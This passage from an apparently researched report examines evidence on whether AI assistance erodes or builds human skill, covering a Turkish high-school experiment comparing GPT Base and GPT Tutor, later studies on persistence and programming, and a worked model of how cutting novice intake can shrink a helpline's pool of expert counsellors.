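
Colonoscopy AI shows a doctor where a polyp is, but not how to search better next time. A live suggestion from AI gives a tutor a complete example of what to say, which she can remember and use with another student. She also sees how the student reacts, whereas a doctor who misses a polyp may never find out. Counsellors often don't learn what happened to a client either.

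The risk applies most directly to software that flags warning signs. A crisis counsellor who is used to an alert about suicidal thoughts may listen less closely for such thoughts, and then miss them when the software is down. The closest evidence is more encouraging. The Kenyan clinicians with AI Consult triggered fewer red alerts over time, though nobody tested them after taking the tool away.

A similar loss of skill among counsellors would also be harder to detect. A laboratory can confirm that a growth was an adenoma, but experts often disagree about whether a reply to a distressed client was good.

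### A chatbot in Turkish maths lessons

The strongest evidence that AI can get in the way of learning comes from students. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024 working paper, published in a journal in 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised on set problems and took an exam on very similar problems without any help.

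The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise in one of three ways. Some had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4. Teachers gave GPT Tutor the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem, and it had instructions to give hints without revealing the full answer.

The table adds each chatbot's estimated effect to the average score of students with only books and notes.

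| Score out of 100 | Books and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with any AI help | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, with no help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice than students with only books, but 17% lower in the exam, a difference of 5.4 points or about 0.2 standard deviations. Students with GPT Tutor did more than twice as well in practice as the books-only group, but no better in the exam. The interval for the difference in their exam scores runs from about 3 points lower to 2 points higher, so a large benefit is unlikely.

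#### Why the guarded tutor did no harm

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both accuracy and willingness to give answers, so the random assignment can't show which difference mattered. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* offers some indirect evidence. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. If its mistakes had taught students the wrong method, students should have done worst in the exam on the types of problem where it most often used faulty reasoning. They didn't, although there was weak evidence that its arithmetic mistakes had such an effect.

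Copying better explains the harm. Students with GPT Base most often asked for the answer, while those with GPT Tutor sent more messages and increasingly tried the problems themselves. The instruction to withhold the full answer therefore probably removed most of the harm. The teachers' solutions probably did more to raise practice scores, because they made the hints correct.

A current model would get nearly all of these problems right, but that wouldn't stop students from copying its answers. They might copy more, since they would have less reason to check.

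Students with GPT Base didn't realise they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't.

The exam came straight after practice, so the experiment can't show how much students knew a month later. It also measures failure to gain skill rather than deskilling, because students were still learning the methods.

### Later experiments

People may also do worse without AI because they give up sooner. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading comprehension questions. Those who started with AI help and then lost it got 76% of the last three questions right, compared with 89% for those who never had it. The group that lost AI help also skipped more questions. People don't lose the ability to read in a few minutes, so this group was probably making less effort.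 Testing people straight after the tool is removed can therefore make a brief slump look like lost skill, which may have happened in Poland too. Testing them again a few weeks later would help to tell the two apart.

Performance with AI is also a poor guide to performance without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players with AI help finished a board game with an average of 27 of the 64 discs, compared with 22 for players without it. The players who had AI help had no reliable advantage in later rounds without it, though they still rated their performance higher. Those who did better with AI tended to do worse without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people similarly solved fewer logic puzzles a minute on their own than would be expected from their scores with AI. Participants chose whether to ask for help,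 so weaker solvers may have asked more often.

Shen and Tamkin got a similar result with adults learning something close to a job skill. According to *Brainrot* (2026), they studied 52 novice programmers, and those given an AI assistant ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code and did not work significantly faster. The losses were greatest among people who used the AI passively.

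Better design seems to prevent skill loss more reliably than it improves skill. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback meant to help people decide when to leave part of a task to AI. On a later test without AI, people who got this feedback did about as well as people who had never used AI, but not better. GPT Tutor had the same result.

One longer follow-up did find a gain. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, studied 770 students on a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools. All had a chatbot that avoided giving answers until they had made an effort. For a random half, software also chose each practice problem, based partly on how the student had talked to the chatbot and edited earlier code. Those students scored 0.15 SD higher than the others on a written exam without AI.

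Every student had the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot itself helped or harmed them. It does show that AI can improve unaided performance over several months when it gets students to practise at the right level. The researchers think students learned more because they were more engaged.

### Tutors, counsellors and service staff

There seems to be no published trial in which tutors, teachers, counsellors or service staff used an AI tool for several months, lost access to it and were then compared with colleagues who never had it. The closest evidence for service staff comes from the analysis of the support assistant's outages, which lasted hours at most. For counsellors, it comes from the experiments in which trainees wrote unaided replies minutes after getting feedback on simulated practice. Both suggest that people can learn from AI, but they can't show what happens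 after a year of relying on it.

Studies of students are usually short as well. Chung and colleagues examined 44 studies of ChatGPT's effect on learning and found that 31 lasted eight weeks or less. The Khanmigo trial in Tennessee lasted two years, but it measured students' learning, not tutors' skill.

Companies have missed easy chances to test what happens to skill when the tool is taken away. If FEV had switched Tutor CoPilot off for everyone for a few weeks after the trial, it could have compared the two groups' unaided teaching. That test could not have shown the effect of a year's use, since the tutors had the tool for only two months, and a few weeks of exit tickets might have missed a small difference.

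### Where future experts come from

A company that stops training new experts can run out of them, even if its experienced staff keep all their skills. *Ontological deskilling* describes a concern among writers on medical AI that trainees lose chances to repeat a task, get corrected and consolidate what they have learned. According to *Deskilling dilemma*, trainee doctors who see too few common cases may never learn to recognise the patterns that experts rely on.

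How much a worker's skill suffers depends on what the AI takes over. With coaching, a novice still talks to every student or client, so she gets plenty of practice. She may learn less from it if the AI always works out what the student has misunderstood. AI coaching also depends on experts. Experienced teachers supplied the method behind Tutor CoPilot, and the support assistant was trained on top agents' chats.

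A novice who approves AI drafts sees many cases but seldom has to think of a reply herself. Yet the arrangement relies on her judgement. Eedi's tutors, for example, had learned to teach without LearnLM. In the earlier example of an AI that is wrong in 2% of drafts, reviewers cut the share of wrong replies to 1.3%. If the next generation of reviewers catches only 40% of the errors and spoils one good draft in 100, the share rises to 2.2%, and the company would send slightly fewer wrong replies without them.

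When AI replaces workers, they lose practice altogether, often starting with the easy cases that beginners would learn on. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment in which a chatbot spoke to customers first and filtered out those who weren't interested. Low-skilled sales agents took longer over their calls because they had only the harder customers, while skilled agents benefited more. A beginner who handles only the chats that AI has failed to resolve is in a similar position.

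A shortage of experts could take years to appear. Suppose a helpline has 100 expert counsellors and loses a tenth of them each year. It replaces them by taking on ten novices a year, who each need three years to become experts. The helpline then gives the simple conversations to AI and cuts its intake of novices by three-quarters. The number of experts stays at 100 for three years, because people already in training keep qualifying. Five years after that, it has fallen to 69, and it eventually settles at 25.

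Twenty-five may be enough if the AI handles most conversations well and needs few reviewers. The helpline has a problem only if its need for experts falls more slowly than its intake of novices. That could easily happen in counselling, where the conversations the AI can't handle are likely to be the most dangerous. It is less of a worry for parcel refunds, which a new employee can learn to handle in weeks.

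### Can coaching train novices faster?

If novices with an AI coach become experts sooner, a company could train fewer of them, or train them for less time, and still have enough experts. The best-known evidence that they do is how quickly new agents at the software company improved with the assistant. But the company measured this while the agents were using the assistant, so the result mixes what they had learned with what the assistant was doing for them. The outages are better evidence of learning, though mostly for agents who had started work before the company introduced the assistant.

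Studies of colonoscopy give mixed evidence on whether skills gained with AI last without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later did better when working independently. With only six doctors, a single talented trainee could account for much of the difference. In the larger Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors did clearly better with AI, but the gain didn't last once the AI was taken away.

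Whether novices learn from AI seems to depend on what it gives them and when. A student can't use a copied answer to one maths problem on the next, but a support agent who copies a question that helps diagnose a login fault can ask it again the following day. This may be why the agents who followed suggestions most closely also seemed to learn the most. Some of Eedi's tutors said they had picked up new ways of explaining things from LearnLM's drafts.

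Feedback after an attempt is a safer way to train novices, because they have to do the thinking first. Trainee counsellors who received this feedback wrote more empathic replies in their next unaided chat than trainees who had only practised. There is much less evidence that novices learn from suggestions shown before they make their own attempt. None of these studies lasted long enough to show whether AI had helped novices become experts.

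A company could make live suggestions more like feedback by having new tutors type their own reply before the AI's version appears. Students would then wait longer for each reply. A company might accept that for tutors' first few months if it expects them to stay for years, but it has little reason to if most leave within a year, because another employer would get most of the benefit.
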